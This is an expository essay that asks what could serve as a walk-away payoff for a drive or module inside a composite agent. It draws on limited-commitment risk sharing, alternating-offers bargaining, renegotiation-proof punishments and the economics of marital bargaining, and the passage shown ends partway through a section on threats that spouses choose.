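# What Counts as an Outside Option for a Component That Cannot Leave Its Agent

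## What a walk-away payoff does when no one enforces the agreement

In economics, an outside option is what a party gets by ending a relationship and going elsewhere, such as a worker's next-best job or the income of a farmer who stops dealing with the neighbours. When no court enforces an agreement, a party keeps to it only while that is better than leaving, so the others must leave it at least as well off as it would be if it walked away.

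Several fields also describe a single mind as a group of parties. Psychologists write of competing drives, machine-learning researchers build agents from modules with separate goals, and some philosophers imagine rival moral theories bargaining inside one undecided person. A composite agent is an agent whose behaviour results from several components with partly conflicting interests. A component can be a drive, a module, a subagent or a moral theory, as long as the theorist treats it as having interests of its own. Drives may not really be parties in this sense.

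Agreements between an agent's components resemble the unenforced agreements that economists study, because no court enforces them. But a component such as a hunger drive cannot leave its agent the way a worker can leave a firm, so something else would have to play the role that the walk-away payoff plays between people. To judge the candidates, we need to know exactly what that role is.

### Two farmers without a court

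Two farmers each live off one field. Every season a coin toss decides which of them brings in a harvest of size 1 and which gets nothing. The food does not keep. A farmer who eats an amount x gets a payoff of √x, so the first half of a harvest is worth more than the second. Eating all of it gives 1, eating half gives 0.707, and eating nothing gives 0. A farmer who lives alone gets an average payoff of 0.5 a season. If the two always split the harvest, each gets 0.707 every season, so both would agree to split it.

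The problem arises after the coin lands, when the lucky farmer has to give away half a harvest in exchange for a promise about later seasons. Giving it away lowers the farmer's utility from 1 to 0.707. Economists call this limited commitment, meaning that the parties keep an agreement only while keeping it is worth more to them than breaking it. Such arrangements are still common. Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, points to the many societies that shared risk through reciprocal gifts although no "gift police" made anyone give.

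What holds the arrangement together is the participation constraint, the condition that an agreement gives each party at least what it would get by abandoning it. It has to hold in every season and for whoever is most tempted, since a farmer who was glad to sign in spring may think again in autumn. For the lucky farmer it reads:

today's payoff from sharing + δ × (value of sharing from next season on) ≥ today's payoff from keeping everything + δ × (value of living alone from next season on)

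Here δ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next period's payoff relative to this one's. A low δ can mean that the farmer is impatient or doubts there will be a next season together.

With δ = 0.5, splitting equally for ever is worth 0.707/(1 − 0.5) = 1.414, while keeping the whole harvest and living alone afterwards is worth 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The lucky farmer therefore keeps the harvest, and the equal split fails even though both farmers prefer it to living alone. Kocherlakota uses these numbers to show that full sharing can be out of reach. If the lucky farmer hands over 36% instead of half, sharing and walking away are both worth exactly 1.5, so a village with no court can still have partial insurance. How much insurance it loses depends on patience. The published version of the work, *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota,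 1996), shows that sufficiently patient people end up sharing fully in the long run, while the best arrangement less patient people can sustain remains imperfect.

### What the walk-away payoff is in the economic models

Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall worked out this logic for wages in 1988. In their model, a risk-averse worker has a long-term agreement with a risk-neutral employer, who smooths the worker's pay. Either can leave at any time. The worker's walk-away payoff is the value of working from then on at the spot-market wage, the going rate for casual labour, which varies randomly.

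*Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market*, a later survey by Thomas and Worrall (2007), gives the general form. At every date, the worker's expected future under the contract must be worth at least χ − C, where χ is the value of the outside option and C is the cost of quitting. The firm faces a corresponding condition. Under the best contract that meets both conditions, the wage stays the same until the worker would rather leave, and then the firm raises it by just enough to keep the worker. If the firm would rather end the match, the wage falls by just enough to keep the firm. The walk-away payoff therefore changes the wage even if the worker never leaves, but it has no effect on the current wage while neither side would rather leave.

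For Kocherlakota's two agents, walking away means autarky, in which each consumes only its own uncertain income from then on. He proves that autarky is the worst outcome an agent can be threatened with in any self-sustaining arrangement, because the agent can always refuse to give anything and nobody can take its income by force.

*Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) starts from the same autarky payoff but subtracts a penalty, P. Villagers who break a promise lose all future insurance and may also suffer this direct penalty, such as peer pressure or a reprimand before the village council. If U is a household's expected gain over autarky, the participation constraint becomes U ≥ −P. A household facing a penalty will therefore stay in an arrangement even if it expects to be somewhat worse off from then on than under autarky.

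Ligon and colleagues compared their model's predictions for households in three Indian villages with what the households consumed. The model did better than the assumption of full insurance and could account for how consumption responded to changes in income, but it overestimated how much wealthier households consumed. This is decent evidence that walk-away payoffs shape what people share, though it comes from households that have their own fields and incomes.

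In each of these models, the walk-away payoff comes from something the party can reach without the other party's help. The worker can get a job on the spot market without the old employer's approval, and the farmer's field yields a crop even if the farmer and the neighbour are not on speaking terms.

### One body, several drives

A drive has no walk-away payoff. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a small simulation. An agent moves around a grid and has to keep four internal levels, comparable to blood sugar or hydration, close to their set points. The levels drain constantly, and each resource is concentrated in a different part of the grid. When the agent stands on a rich patch of one resource, it tops up one level while the other three run down.

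In one version of the agent, each level has its own learning module, which receives reward for that level alone. Every module assigns a value to each possible move, and the agent nearly always makes the move with the highest summed value. The modules favor different moves, but, as Dulberg and colleagues write, agents "only have one body with which to act", so when one module dominates, the others are "dragged along". They count this as an advantage, because the other modules are exposed to parts of the grid they would not have chosen. The modular agent needed almost no random exploration to match or beat the best agents that learned from a single combined reward. It also performed better when the experimenters froze one of the four levels at an unfamiliar value halfway through.

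Nothing in that design corresponds to walking away. A module whose level is running low cannot separate from the body and forage on its own. It also has no agreement to break, because a fixed rule adds up the modules' values. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of this line of research, describes a similar architecture in which independent sub-agents each learn one need and compete when the agent selects an action. That competition need not involve agreement. The economic models become relevant only if a component could keep to a compromise or disrupt it, and if something happens to the component afterwards.

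Some theories of composite agents include a walk-away payoff without calling it one. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, where a high probability stands for a strong preference. To combine several subagents they multiply the distributions together, with a weight for each, and rescale. Subagent i counts as benefiting when

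E_P[W_i] ≥ E_{P_i}[W_i]

where W_i is its welfare, P is the combined distribution and P_i is its own. In words, the subagent expects to do at least as well under the combined distribution as under its own alone. This has the shape of a participation constraint, and it has bite. If there are only two possible outcomes and welfare is the logarithm of a subagent's own probabilities, two subagents that disagree can never combine so that one gains and neither loses. With three or more outcomes, some groups can combine to everyone's benefit.

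Lee and colleagues also prove that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses. Their example is a desire to sleep inside an agent whose group wants productivity. By their standard, that desire would do better on its own. But the right-hand side of the inequality describes a world in which the subagent's distribution governs alone, and the theory includes no step by which a desire to sleep could bring that about. The comparison clearly shows who benefits, but that world could serve the desire as a field serves a farmer only if the desire could fall back on it.

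### Two drives and one day

We can compare the candidates in a simple example. Two drives, say hunger and curiosity, share each day of one animal's life. A drive that gets a share s of the day receives a payoff of √s, so an equal split gives each √0.5 ≈ 0.707. Either drive can also break the arrangement and take the whole day, which gives it 1 today and a payoff v on every later day. Here v is the fallback payoff, the general term for whatever a party gets once cooperation stops, whether it leaves the relationship or stays in it without an agreement.

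Write c for the daily payoff from the compromise and D for the payoff on the day a drive breaks it. Keeping the compromise for ever is worth c/(1 − δ). Breaking it is worth D today plus δv/(1 − δ) for all the days after. The compromise therefore lasts if

c/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δv/(1 − δ)

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives c ≥ (1 − δ)D + δv. The right-hand side is an average of the temptation and the fallback, with more weight on the fallback the more the future counts. As long as the temptation beats the fallback (D > v), rearranging for δ gives the general condition:

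δ ≥ (D − c)/(D − v)

The numerator is what a drive gains today by breaking the deal, and the denominator is how much its payoff drops from today to the days that follow. In the example, D is 1 and c is 0.707, so the condition becomes δ ≥ 0.293/(1 − v).

| Fallback payoff v on each later day | Smallest δ at which the equal split lasts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.293 |
| 0.25 | 0.391 |
| 0.5 | 0.586 |
| 0.6 | 0.732 |
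| 0.7 | 0.976 |
| 0.707 or more | none |

The row for v = 0.5 is the farmers' case, since a farmer averages 0.5 alone, and it shows why the equal split failed there at δ = 0.5. The drives are in a harder position than the farmers in one respect, because either drive can seize any day, while a farmer with no harvest has nothing to grab.

The formula shows when a compromise can last, but parties who could sustain one may still fail to reach it. It has some predictive value among people. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled experiments in which volunteers repeatedly chose between cooperating with each other and exploiting each other. They found cooperation more likely where the payoffs and the importance of future rounds could support it.

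Under the formula, a better fallback makes a drive harder to satisfy. With δ at 0.5, a drive with v = 0 will keep any arrangement that gives it at least 0.5 a day, which takes a quarter of the day. A drive with v = 0.5 needs 0.75, which takes about 56% of the day. These two drives can reach a deal, but the one with the better fallback must get between 56% and 75% of the day. It gets more than half without being more urgent, or more useful to the animal, than the other. If both have v = 0.5, they need about 112% of the day, so no division can satisfy both. *Optimal Insurance with Limited Commitment in a Finite Horizon* (Jeon, Koo and Park, 2019) describes the same pressure in insurance contracts where the insurer can commit and the customer can walk away. In the standard result, the payment starts low and ratchets up each time the customer's own income reaches a new high.

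The other consequence, which is counterintuitive, is that making everyone's fallback worse makes compromise easier to sustain. Kocherlakota notes that if incomes become riskier while the average and the best possible income stay the same, living alone gets worse and full sharing gets easier. Ligon and colleagues add penalties that have the same effect, and prove that large enough penalties can sustain full insurance however little the parties care about the future. In the two-drive example, a one-off penalty of 0.293 on the day of the breach would be enough, because it cancels the whole gain from breaking the deal.

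A better walk-away payoff can also weaken an agreement. Ligon and colleagues point out that giving villagers a way to store goods can leave them worse off, because a household with stored goods has less to lose by breaking its insurance agreement with its neighbours. (Storage can also help, since a household can use its goods as a bond.) They add that a good enough savings account would end the insurance altogether if nothing else punished a breach.

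Whether the equal split survives therefore depends heavily on v. When v is 0, fairly impatient drives can sustain it, but when v is 0.7, the drives must care about tomorrow almost as much as today. The farmer's v comes from the field, and an economist could measure the crop. Hunger's v has to come from inside the same animal, unless a designer or theorist has simply written in a number. It could come from what hunger could get by fighting for control of behaviour or withholding effort, from damage to something all the drives use, or from a breakdown of the whole animal.

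## Leaving, deadlock and punishment as three different fallbacks

In the two-drive example, v was what a drive gets each day after the compromise ends. Economists set v in at least three ways. It can be what a party gets if it leaves for good, if it stays while nobody agrees on anything, or if it stays and the others punish it for breaking the deal. "Outside option" is often used loosely for all of these, although they affect an agreement differently and a component can only have the ones that involve staying.

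### Walking out and getting stuck

Binmore and Eguia (2017), in *Bargaining with Outside Options*, distinguish two ways talks can fail. The breakdown point is the pair of payoffs, called outside options, that the parties get if one walks out for good and both take the best alternative they can find. The deadlock point is the pair of deadlock payoffs they get if they bargain forever without agreeing or breaking off. In a wage dispute, the breakdown point depends on what the worker could earn at another firm and what the firm could produce with another worker, while the deadlock point depends on what each side lives on during a strike.

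The choice between them matters because the standard formula for predicting a bargain takes a fallback as input. The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, a list of each party's fallback payoff. When two parties divide a benefit of 1 and value it linearly, each gets its fallback payoff plus half of what remains after both fallback payoffs are subtracted. The formula works with any list of fallback payoffs, so the theorist has to decide whether they describe leaving, deadlock or punishment.

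Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, looked for guidance in the process of bargaining itself. They studied two models in which the parties take turns to make offers. In one, the parties want to settle because delay is costly. In the other, they want to settle because the talks might collapse. Both models lead to a Nash bargaining solution once the cost or the risk becomes very small, but the fallback that belongs in the formula is different. (The word "breakdown" is a nuisance here. In the 1986 article it means a collapse that strikes at random, while for Binmore and Eguia it means that someone chose to leave.)

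### Why an outside option only sets a floor

Suppose A and B take turns proposing how to divide a benefit of 1. Whoever refuses an offer makes the next one a round later, and the discount factor δ now applies to each round. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that this game has a single equilibrium, meaning a pair of plans that remain best replies to each other at every point the game could reach. In that equilibrium, A and B agree at once.

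In the agreement, A's share is X when A makes the offer and x when B makes it. B offers A just enough to stop A from refusing and waiting a round, so x = δX. A does the same with B, so 1 − X = δ(1 − x). With δ = 0.9, A gets 0.526 when proposing and 0.474 when responding. As δ approaches 1, the advantage of going first disappears and both shares approach 0.5.

If A now has an outside option worth 0.4, which it can take after refusing an offer, it could threaten to leave unless it gets more than half. But if B refuses, A would stay, because making a counter-offer is worth 0.474 and leaving is worth only 0.4. The threat isn't credible, meaning that A wouldn't want to carry it out, so B can ignore it. With very patient parties, A gets 0.5, as it would without the option.

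If the option is worth 0.6, A really would leave rather than settle for 0.474, so B has to offer 0.6. But B has no reason to offer more than that, because at 0.6 A gains nothing by leaving. A's share is 0.6. (With δ = 0.9 it would be 0.64 if A made the first offer, but this advantage also disappears as δ approaches 1.)

A deadlock payoff of 0.4 has a different effect. Suppose that A receives a small income in every round without an agreement, and that this income would be worth 0.4 in total if the deadlock lasted for ever. With δ = 0.9 that is 0.04 a round. Refusing an offer now costs A less, because the income keeps coming in while the talks drag on. B must therefore offer

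x = 0.4(1 − δ) + δX

while the condition for B's acceptance stays the same. Solving the two equations gives x = (0.4 + δ)/(1 + δ) and X = (1 + 0.4δ)/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, A gets 0.684 or 0.716, depending on who proposes, and as δ approaches 1 both approach 0.7. That is the Nash bargaining solution with A's fallback set at 0.4, since 0.4 plus half of the remaining 0.6 is 0.7.

A collects the deadlock income without giving anything up, so that income improves A's position in every round. A has to abandon the agreement to collect the outside option, and will do so only if the agreement is worse.

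| Size of A's fallback | A's share if it is a deadlock payoff | A's share if it is an outside option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Economists call the pattern in the last column the outside option principle. An outside option changes the bargain only if it is better than what its owner would have got anyway, and then the owner gets exactly the value of the option.

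The two kinds of fallback can also operate together. If A has a deadlock payoff of 0.4 and an outside option of 0.6, A still gets 0.7 and the outside option has no effect. If B has the outside option instead, and it is worth 0.4, B gets 0.4 and A gets 0.6, because B would otherwise get only 0.3. B's option would have no effect in an equal bargain.

Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, tells them apart by asking whether the parties still have anything to bargain about after someone carries out the threat. In one example, a miner has promised to restore the topsoil on a farmer's land. The work would cost the miner $30,000 and is worth only $8,000 to the farmer, so the miner would like to pay to be released from the promise. Splitting the difference gives a payment of $19,000. But once the soil is restored, the parties have nothing to bargain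 about, so the farmer's right to insist on the work is an outside option, and the miner can offer $8,000 and wait.

Wickelgren contrasts this with a contract to deliver coal every month, at a monthly loss of 10 to the seller and a monthly gain of 2 to the buyer. With a monthly δ of 0.9, those streams are worth 100 and 20. The buyer can insist on deliveries while bargaining, so the monthly payoffs act as deadlock payoffs, and the seller pays 60 to get out of the contract. The seller could also break the contract and pay damages of 80, but that option doesn't affect the settlement because 60 is cheaper.

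Most of what one drive could do to another seems to resemble the coal contract, because a drive that obstructs the others today is still in the same animal tomorrow, with the same issues left to settle. If so, the deadlock column of the table is the one that applies to components, and even a modest ability to do well during a stand-off would have some value.

A collapse that nobody chooses also shifts the whole split. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, treat it as a separate kind of failure alongside exit and endless impasse. Suppose that endless impasse is worth 0 to both sides and that a random collapse would leave party i with b. If collapse strikes at rate λ and the party discounts the future at rate ρ, its entry in the disagreement point is

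q = λb/(λ + ρ)

Suppose a collapse would leave A with 0.4 and B with nothing. If λ and ρ are equal, A's fallback in the formula is 0.2 and its share is 0.6. If the risk of collapse is much more pressing than impatience, the fallback approaches 0.4 and the share approaches 0.7. The collapse payoff affects A's share because a random collapse does not depend on anyone's willingness to cause it, whereas opting out is a strategic decision, as *Outside Options* (Muthoo, 2009) stresses.

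One weakness of the outside option principle is that it assumes a party can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always gets a last chance to improve its terms. This fits a bazaar, where a trader can call out a better price as the customer walks away. If the party making the offer can also leave as soon as the other refuses, as over the telephone, it may be able to make a credible final offer. Sloof (2005), in *Opting Out*, compared the two rules in the laboratory and found qualified support for the theory that the first proposer does much better under the telephone rule.

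A deeper problem arises when the option's value depends on another bargain. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller who can deal with either of two buyers. Suppose the first buyer values the good at 1 and the second at 0.6. The principle predicts a sale to the first buyer at 0.6. But if behaviour can depend on which earlier talks failed, patient parties can end up at any price from 0.5 to 1. The price can fall below 0.6 if everyone expects the seller to go back to whichever buyer has just refused, because the buyers then hardly compete. It can rise towards 1 if a refusal by the first buyer would lead to a long spell of fruitless talks with the second. Abreu and Manea recover the principle by ruling out extreme versions of both patterns. A drive whose fallback was to ally with another drive would face the same difficulty, because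 the two would have to settle the terms of their alliance.

### What people do with outside options

Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton tested the principle in *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989). London School of Economics students who had not studied bargaining theory made alternating offers in a game where one side had an outside option. If people split the difference, with the option as the disagreement point, any increase in the option should raise its owner's share. Under the principle, a small option should have no effect, and a large one should give its owner exactly what it is worth. According to Wickelgren, the principle predicted the results much better than splitting the difference did.

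The result is less clear-cut than it looks, because the principle and a simple preference for equality often lead to the same split. When an option is idle, the principle gives each party half, which a fair-minded student might also propose without any calculation.

*On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) gives some idea of how much equality influences what people agree to. In the experiment, 210 people in Paris and Tokyo played the owners of virtual chicken farms. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 hens and could chat freely by text. If they failed to agree, each farm would receive a set number of hens as its fallback. Across twelve situations, the most frequent agreement gave both sides equal earnings. In five of the situations, equal earnings left one side with less than its fallback, but a significant fraction of pairs still chose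 them. They rarely did so when one side would have had to give up 62% or more of its fallback. On average, agreements came closest to the "deal-me-out" rule, which picks the most equal division that gives nobody less than their fallback. The Nash bargaining solution, with the fallback as the disagreement point, fit the agreements poorly.

Other experiments fit the theory less well. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied discounting, outside options, the risk of termination and who moved first, and their data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted. Even so, behaviour tended to differ more between conditions where the predictions differed more. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position*, call it a recurring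 puzzle that people exploit a strong position less than they could in theory.

For people, then, the evidence favours the idea of a floor but not the exact numbers, and a norm of equal shares explains much of their behaviour. That norm presumably doesn't apply to drives such as hunger, so an argument about drives has to rest on the logic of the models, with only limited support from these experiments.

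### Punishment inside a continuing relationship

The models so far concern a single agreement. The two drives have to keep theirs every day, and the consequences of a breach hold them to it. In a repeated game, where the same parties face the same choices many times, one party can punish a breach without leaving, by treating the offender differently from then on.

Abreu (1988) gave this idea its standard form in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*. A plan for the whole relationship consists of an initial path, which lists what everyone does in each period, and a punishment path for any departure from it. Departing from a punishment also triggers a punishment, so a party that fails to help punish someone else can be punished next.

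A punishment, however severe, deters nobody unless the parties would carry it out. The worst that can follow a breach is therefore the equilibrium continuation that is worst for the offender. The offender's average payoff per period in that continuation is the value to use for v in the condition from the two-drive example, c ≥ (1 − δ)D + δv.

This v has a lower bound, the minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a party that sees what they are doing and responds as well as it can. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which two players each get 2 a round if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 3 and the victim gets −1. The minmax payoff is 0, because a player who always cheats never gets less than 0, and an opponent who always cheats can make sure the player never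 gets more.

In this game the worst equilibrium payoff equals the minmax payoff. If both players cheat for ever, neither can gain by changing course alone, so cheating for ever after any breach is an equilibrium punishment with v = 0. With D = 3 and c = 2, cooperation can last if δ is at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 0), or one third. In other games the worst equilibrium can leave a player with more than the minmax payoff, because the other players may have too little incentive to carry out a harsher punishment.

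Leaving is a special case of this. For Kocherlakota's farmers, living alone is the worst that can follow a breach, so the minmax payoff equals the value of walking away. The two differ when the others can still reach the offender. If neighbours could strip a farmer's field each night, the farmer's minmax payoff would be well below the value of farming undisturbed. A drive shares a body with the other drives, so they can always reach it, and the least it can secure depends on what they can do to it there.

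In the alternating-offers model, the fallbacks pick out one division, but in a repeated game they only rule some divisions out. Folk theorems, a group of results about repeated games, assert that any feasible payoffs that respect each party's minimum can arise in equilibrium when the parties discount the future little or not at all (Abreu, Dutta and Smith, 1994, *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*). A low v may therefore let hunger and curiosity sustain either an equal split or a very unequal one.

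### Punishments that both sides would call off

Endless mutual cheating is an odd threat. Suppose one player cheats on Monday. On Tuesday, both players can expect 0 a round if they carry out the punishment and 2 if they return to cooperating, so either could propose that they forget the matter. If both accept, the punishment never happens. If they can foresee this on Monday, nothing deters the cheating.

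Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if the parties would never all be strictly better off switching to what its plan prescribes at some other point. A plan that punishes cheating with endless mutual cheating fails this test if it also has a cooperative part, because both players would prefer to return to that part. The test is minimal, though, and a plan in which everybody cheats forever from the start passes it because the plan contains nothing better to switch to.

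A punishment can survive renegotiation if it makes the punisher better off. In the prisoner's dilemma, the player who cheated cooperates for one round while the other player cheats, and then both go back to cooperating. The offender gets −1 for that round and the victim gets 3, so the victim would lose by forgiving and returning to cooperation, which pays only 2. If the offender refuses to take the loss, the punishment starts again. This works whenever δ is at least one third. The threshold is the same when the punishment is endless mutual cheating, so the possibility of renegotiation doesn't require the players to be more patient here.

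The same device works for the two drives. Suppose that a day on which both fight for control is worth 0.25 to each. The threat of permanent fighting would sustain the equal split at any δ above 0.391, but once the fighting started, both drives would do better to stop. Suppose instead that whenever hunger seizes a day, it must give up the whole of the next one. Seizing a day then brings hunger 1 followed by 0, while keeping the deal would bring 0.707 on both days, so hunger keeps the deal if δ is at least 0.414. Curiosity gets 1 on the day hunger gives up, so it has no reason to waive the penalty. Hunger accepts the penalty because resisting would lead to a day of fighting and then the same penalty.

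Not every relationship allows this kind of compensation. Farrell and Maskin analyse two firms that share a market by restricting output. Without renegotiation, sufficiently patient firms could sustain any division of the monopoly profit that gave both something. With renegotiation, each firm must get more than a ninth of it. To punish a firm that has almost nothing, the other firm would have to flood the market, and it would lose too much of its own large share. If the firms set prices instead of output, each needs almost a third. The possibility of renegotiation can therefore protect a weak party by ruling out the most lopsided deals.

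In one of their games, renegotiation eliminates cooperation. The game is a variant of stone-paper-scissors in which both players lose if they choose the same thing. The players could average a half each by taking turns to win, but a player can't keep the other's payoff low while doing any better itself. No punishment survives renegotiation, so each player gets only the one third it would average by playing at random.

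This matters more for parties who have to go on living together. When nobody can leave, both sides would gain by ending a mutually harmful punishment for as long as it continues. Spouses who stay married and legislators who keep their seats are in this position, whereas a worker who has taken another job or a farmer who has moved to another valley is no longer around to be talked out of leaving. Two drives in one animal are an extreme case, since each can gain from cooperation only with the other.

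If the drives reached their compromise by something like negotiation, they could presumably use the same means to end a harmful punishment. Farrell and Maskin argue that, in general, whatever lets players agree on a good plan at the outset should also let them return to one later. This argument is weaker if evolution or training built in both the compromise and the response to a breach. The drives might then have no way to negotiate an end to the punishment, which could harm every drive and still occur after each breach.

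### Four conditions for a component's fallback

For something inside an agent to do the work of a walk-away payoff, it has to meet four conditions.

1. The component can bring the fallback about alone, as a worker can quit. If a drive needs the others' help to reach its fallback, they can withhold that help, and the fallback protects it from nothing.

2. The fallback has a definite value to the component. Outside options of 0.4 and 0.6 lead to different bargains, so "hunger would do badly" is not enough to work with. Abreu and Manea's seller shows how loose the prediction becomes when the value depends on a further bargain.

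3. The component would carry the threat out if the occasion came. A threat to leave for 0.4 fails this test when staying brings 0.5, and so does a punishment that everyone, the punisher included, would rather call off. Threats chosen mainly for the harm they do to the other side are especially likely to fail it.

4. The fallback can last or recur. Deadlock income strengthens A because it arrives in every round without a deal. Curiosity's single day of compensation keeps hunger honest only because curiosity can claim another after the next breach. If it could do so only once, hunger could seize every day after that without penalty.

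## Marriages and legislatures whose members stay

Economists have long modelled bargaining between parties who stay in a relationship, mainly spouses and legislators. Spouses may live where divorce is illegal or ruinous, and legislators keep their seats however badly a vote goes for them. Theorists therefore had to look for a fallback payoff inside the relationship. For marriage, there is some evidence on whether they chose the right one.

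### Harsh words and burnt toast

The first bargaining models of marriage, from around 1980, used divorce as the disagreement point. Pollak's *Bargaining Power in Marriage* (2005) gives two reasons to doubt that choice. Couples are unlikely to threaten divorce over what to watch on television or have for dinner. And in some societies divorce is legal but so rare that the threat of it can hardly govern bargaining in most marriages. England and Wales, with about 36 million people in 1911, had fewer than 1,000 divorces a year until the First World War.

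Lundberg and Pollak (1993), in *Separate Spheres Bargaining and the Marriage Market*, replaced divorce with an uncooperative marriage, which the economist Theodore Bergstrom described as "harsh words and burnt toast". The couple stay together, but each spouse retreats into the sphere that custom assigns to husbands or wives and decides alone how to spend money there. The wife, for instance, buys what the children need. The husband may give her extra money for this, but no agreement obliges him to.

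Staying married without cooperating is a credible fallback, unlike a threat to leave for something worse. Either spouse can stop cooperating without the other's agreement, and each then does what is best for themselves given what the other does. This arrangement can last for years. It still has some value, since the children get clothes, though probably fewer than if the parents cooperated.

The two fallbacks lead to different predictions. Suppose a cooperative marriage produces a benefit of 1, which the spouses divide by the Nash bargaining solution. Each spouse would get 0.3 in an uncooperative marriage and 0.2 after a divorce, so both fallbacks imply an equal split. Now suppose the government starts paying a child allowance to mothers instead of fathers. In an uncooperative marriage, this moves 0.05 from the husband to the wife. It doesn't change what they would get after a divorce, because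 Lundberg and Pollak assume that a divorced mother would have the children and the allowance under either policy. A new divorce law could instead raise the wife's payoff after divorce from 0.2 to 0.28 without changing what either spouse would get in an uncooperative marriage.

| Change | Wife's share if divorce is the fallback | Wife's share if uncooperative marriage is the fallback |
|---|---|---|
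| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Allowance goes to mothers | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Divorce becomes better for the wife | 0.54 | 0.50 |

In the separate-spheres model, the allowance changes the bargain when the husband would give his wife no extra money in an uncooperative marriage. If he would give her extra, he can cut it by the amount of the allowance and leave both of them where they were.

In a later chapter, *Separate-Spheres Bargaining and the Marriage Market*, Lundberg and Pollak write that divorce becomes the fallback when both spouses would prefer it to an uncooperative marriage. If only one would, the outcome depends on whether the law requires both to consent.

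The alternating-offers model gives a stricter answer, because an outside option matters only if it is worth more than the bargain. A divorce worth 0.4 to each spouse would leave the equal split unchanged, even though an uncooperative marriage is worth only 0.3. Bergstrom applied the model to marriage and concluded that the threat that matters is another evening without cooperation followed by a counter-offer, unless the bargain would leave one spouse worse off than divorce.

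### Two reforms that moved different fallbacks

In the late 1970s, the United Kingdom transferred a substantial child allowance to wives. Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, treated this as a natural experiment and looked for changes in spending in the Family Expenditure Survey. They concentrated on clothing because it is fairly clear who benefits from it. They found strong evidence that spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to men's when the allowance went to wives.

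*Out of the Wallet and into the Purse*, a later study of the same reform, used household-level data on a wider range of goods. It found shifts in spending on men's clothing, children's clothing and men's tobacco, which suggested that children gained at men's expense. Married couples without children showed no similar shifts, so a general change in tastes or prices is an unlikely explanation.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the older view that a couple pools its money and spends it as one person would. They are less informative about which fallback operates. Pollak notes that extra unearned income raises a spouse's payoff both in an uncooperative marriage and after a divorce, so most evidence of this kind can't be used to distinguish the two. The British reform is better evidence if mothers would also have received the allowance after a divorce under the old system, because the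 reform would then have changed payoffs only within marriage. Even then, the couple may not have bargained. The mother may spend the money she receives without the father contesting it, in which case the reform would show the effect of controlling a resource without any threat.

American divorce law provides the opposite experiment. From 1969 on, many states began to allow unilateral divorce, in which one spouse can end the marriage without the other's consent. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2006) compares the 36 states and the District of Columbia that made this change with the 14 states that had made it earlier or never made it. The estimates control for lasting differences between states and nationwide changes from year to year.

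Domestic violence by both husbands and wives fell by roughly 30% in the reforming states. Female suicide fell by 8–16%, and the number of women murdered by their partners fell by 10%, although that decline may have begun before the reforms. Stevenson and Wolfers found no discernible effect on male suicide or on the number of men killed by their wives.

Some of the fall in violence must have come from violent marriages ending, but there were too few additional divorces to explain all of it, even if every one had ended a violent marriage. The rise in divorce was small and faded within a decade, and the proportion of people who were married fell by only about 1–2%. More than 10% of couples had reported some violence during conflicts, so a 30% fall means that at least three couples in a hundred stopped. Stevenson and Wolfers conclude that violence also fell in marriages that continued, because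 the threat to leave had become more credible. The violence data are the weakest part of the evidence. They come from surveys in 1976 and 1985, but much of the reform happened in the early 1970s, so in many states the first survey does not cleanly measure violence before reform.

A model in which uncooperative marriage is always the fallback predicts no such change, so the outside option seems to matter in some marriages, which is compatible with the British evidence. In a marriage where non-cooperation would give the wife 0.1 and her violent husband 0.5, bargaining from there gives her 0.3. If a new law raises her payoff after divorce from 0.2 to 0.4, she would rather leave than accept 0.3, so her share rises to 0.4. In the ordinary marriage in the table, a divorce payoff of 0.28 would have no effect if the couple bargained by alternating offers, because the wife already gets 0.5. Stevenson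 and Wolfers studied the worst marriages, where the theory predicts that an exit should matter.

A drive inside an animal can be in the same position as that wife, with 0.1 against 0.5 whenever cooperation stops, but no reform of the divorce laws could help it, because it cannot leave. Only the British experiment has a counterpart inside an agent, since something could change what hunger or curiosity gets while they are not cooperating, for example by moving the food closer to where the animal sleeps.

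Lundberg and Pollak point out that if couples could make binding agreements before marrying, men in new marriages would promise their wives less by exactly the amount of the allowance, and the reform would help only women who were already married. This does not apply to drives, because they do not choose which animal to join, so no earlier bargain can cancel a change in their fallbacks.

### Threats that the spouses choose

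*Estimating Intra-Household Bargaining Power When Outside Options Are Endogenous* (Chavas and Klein, 2020) models a household in which each partner chooses a threat, such as divorce, violence, neglecting chores or damaging shared assets. One example is a farmer who refuses to share fertiliser for the other partner's crops. The partners choose their threats first, then bargain over the household's resources with those threats in place.

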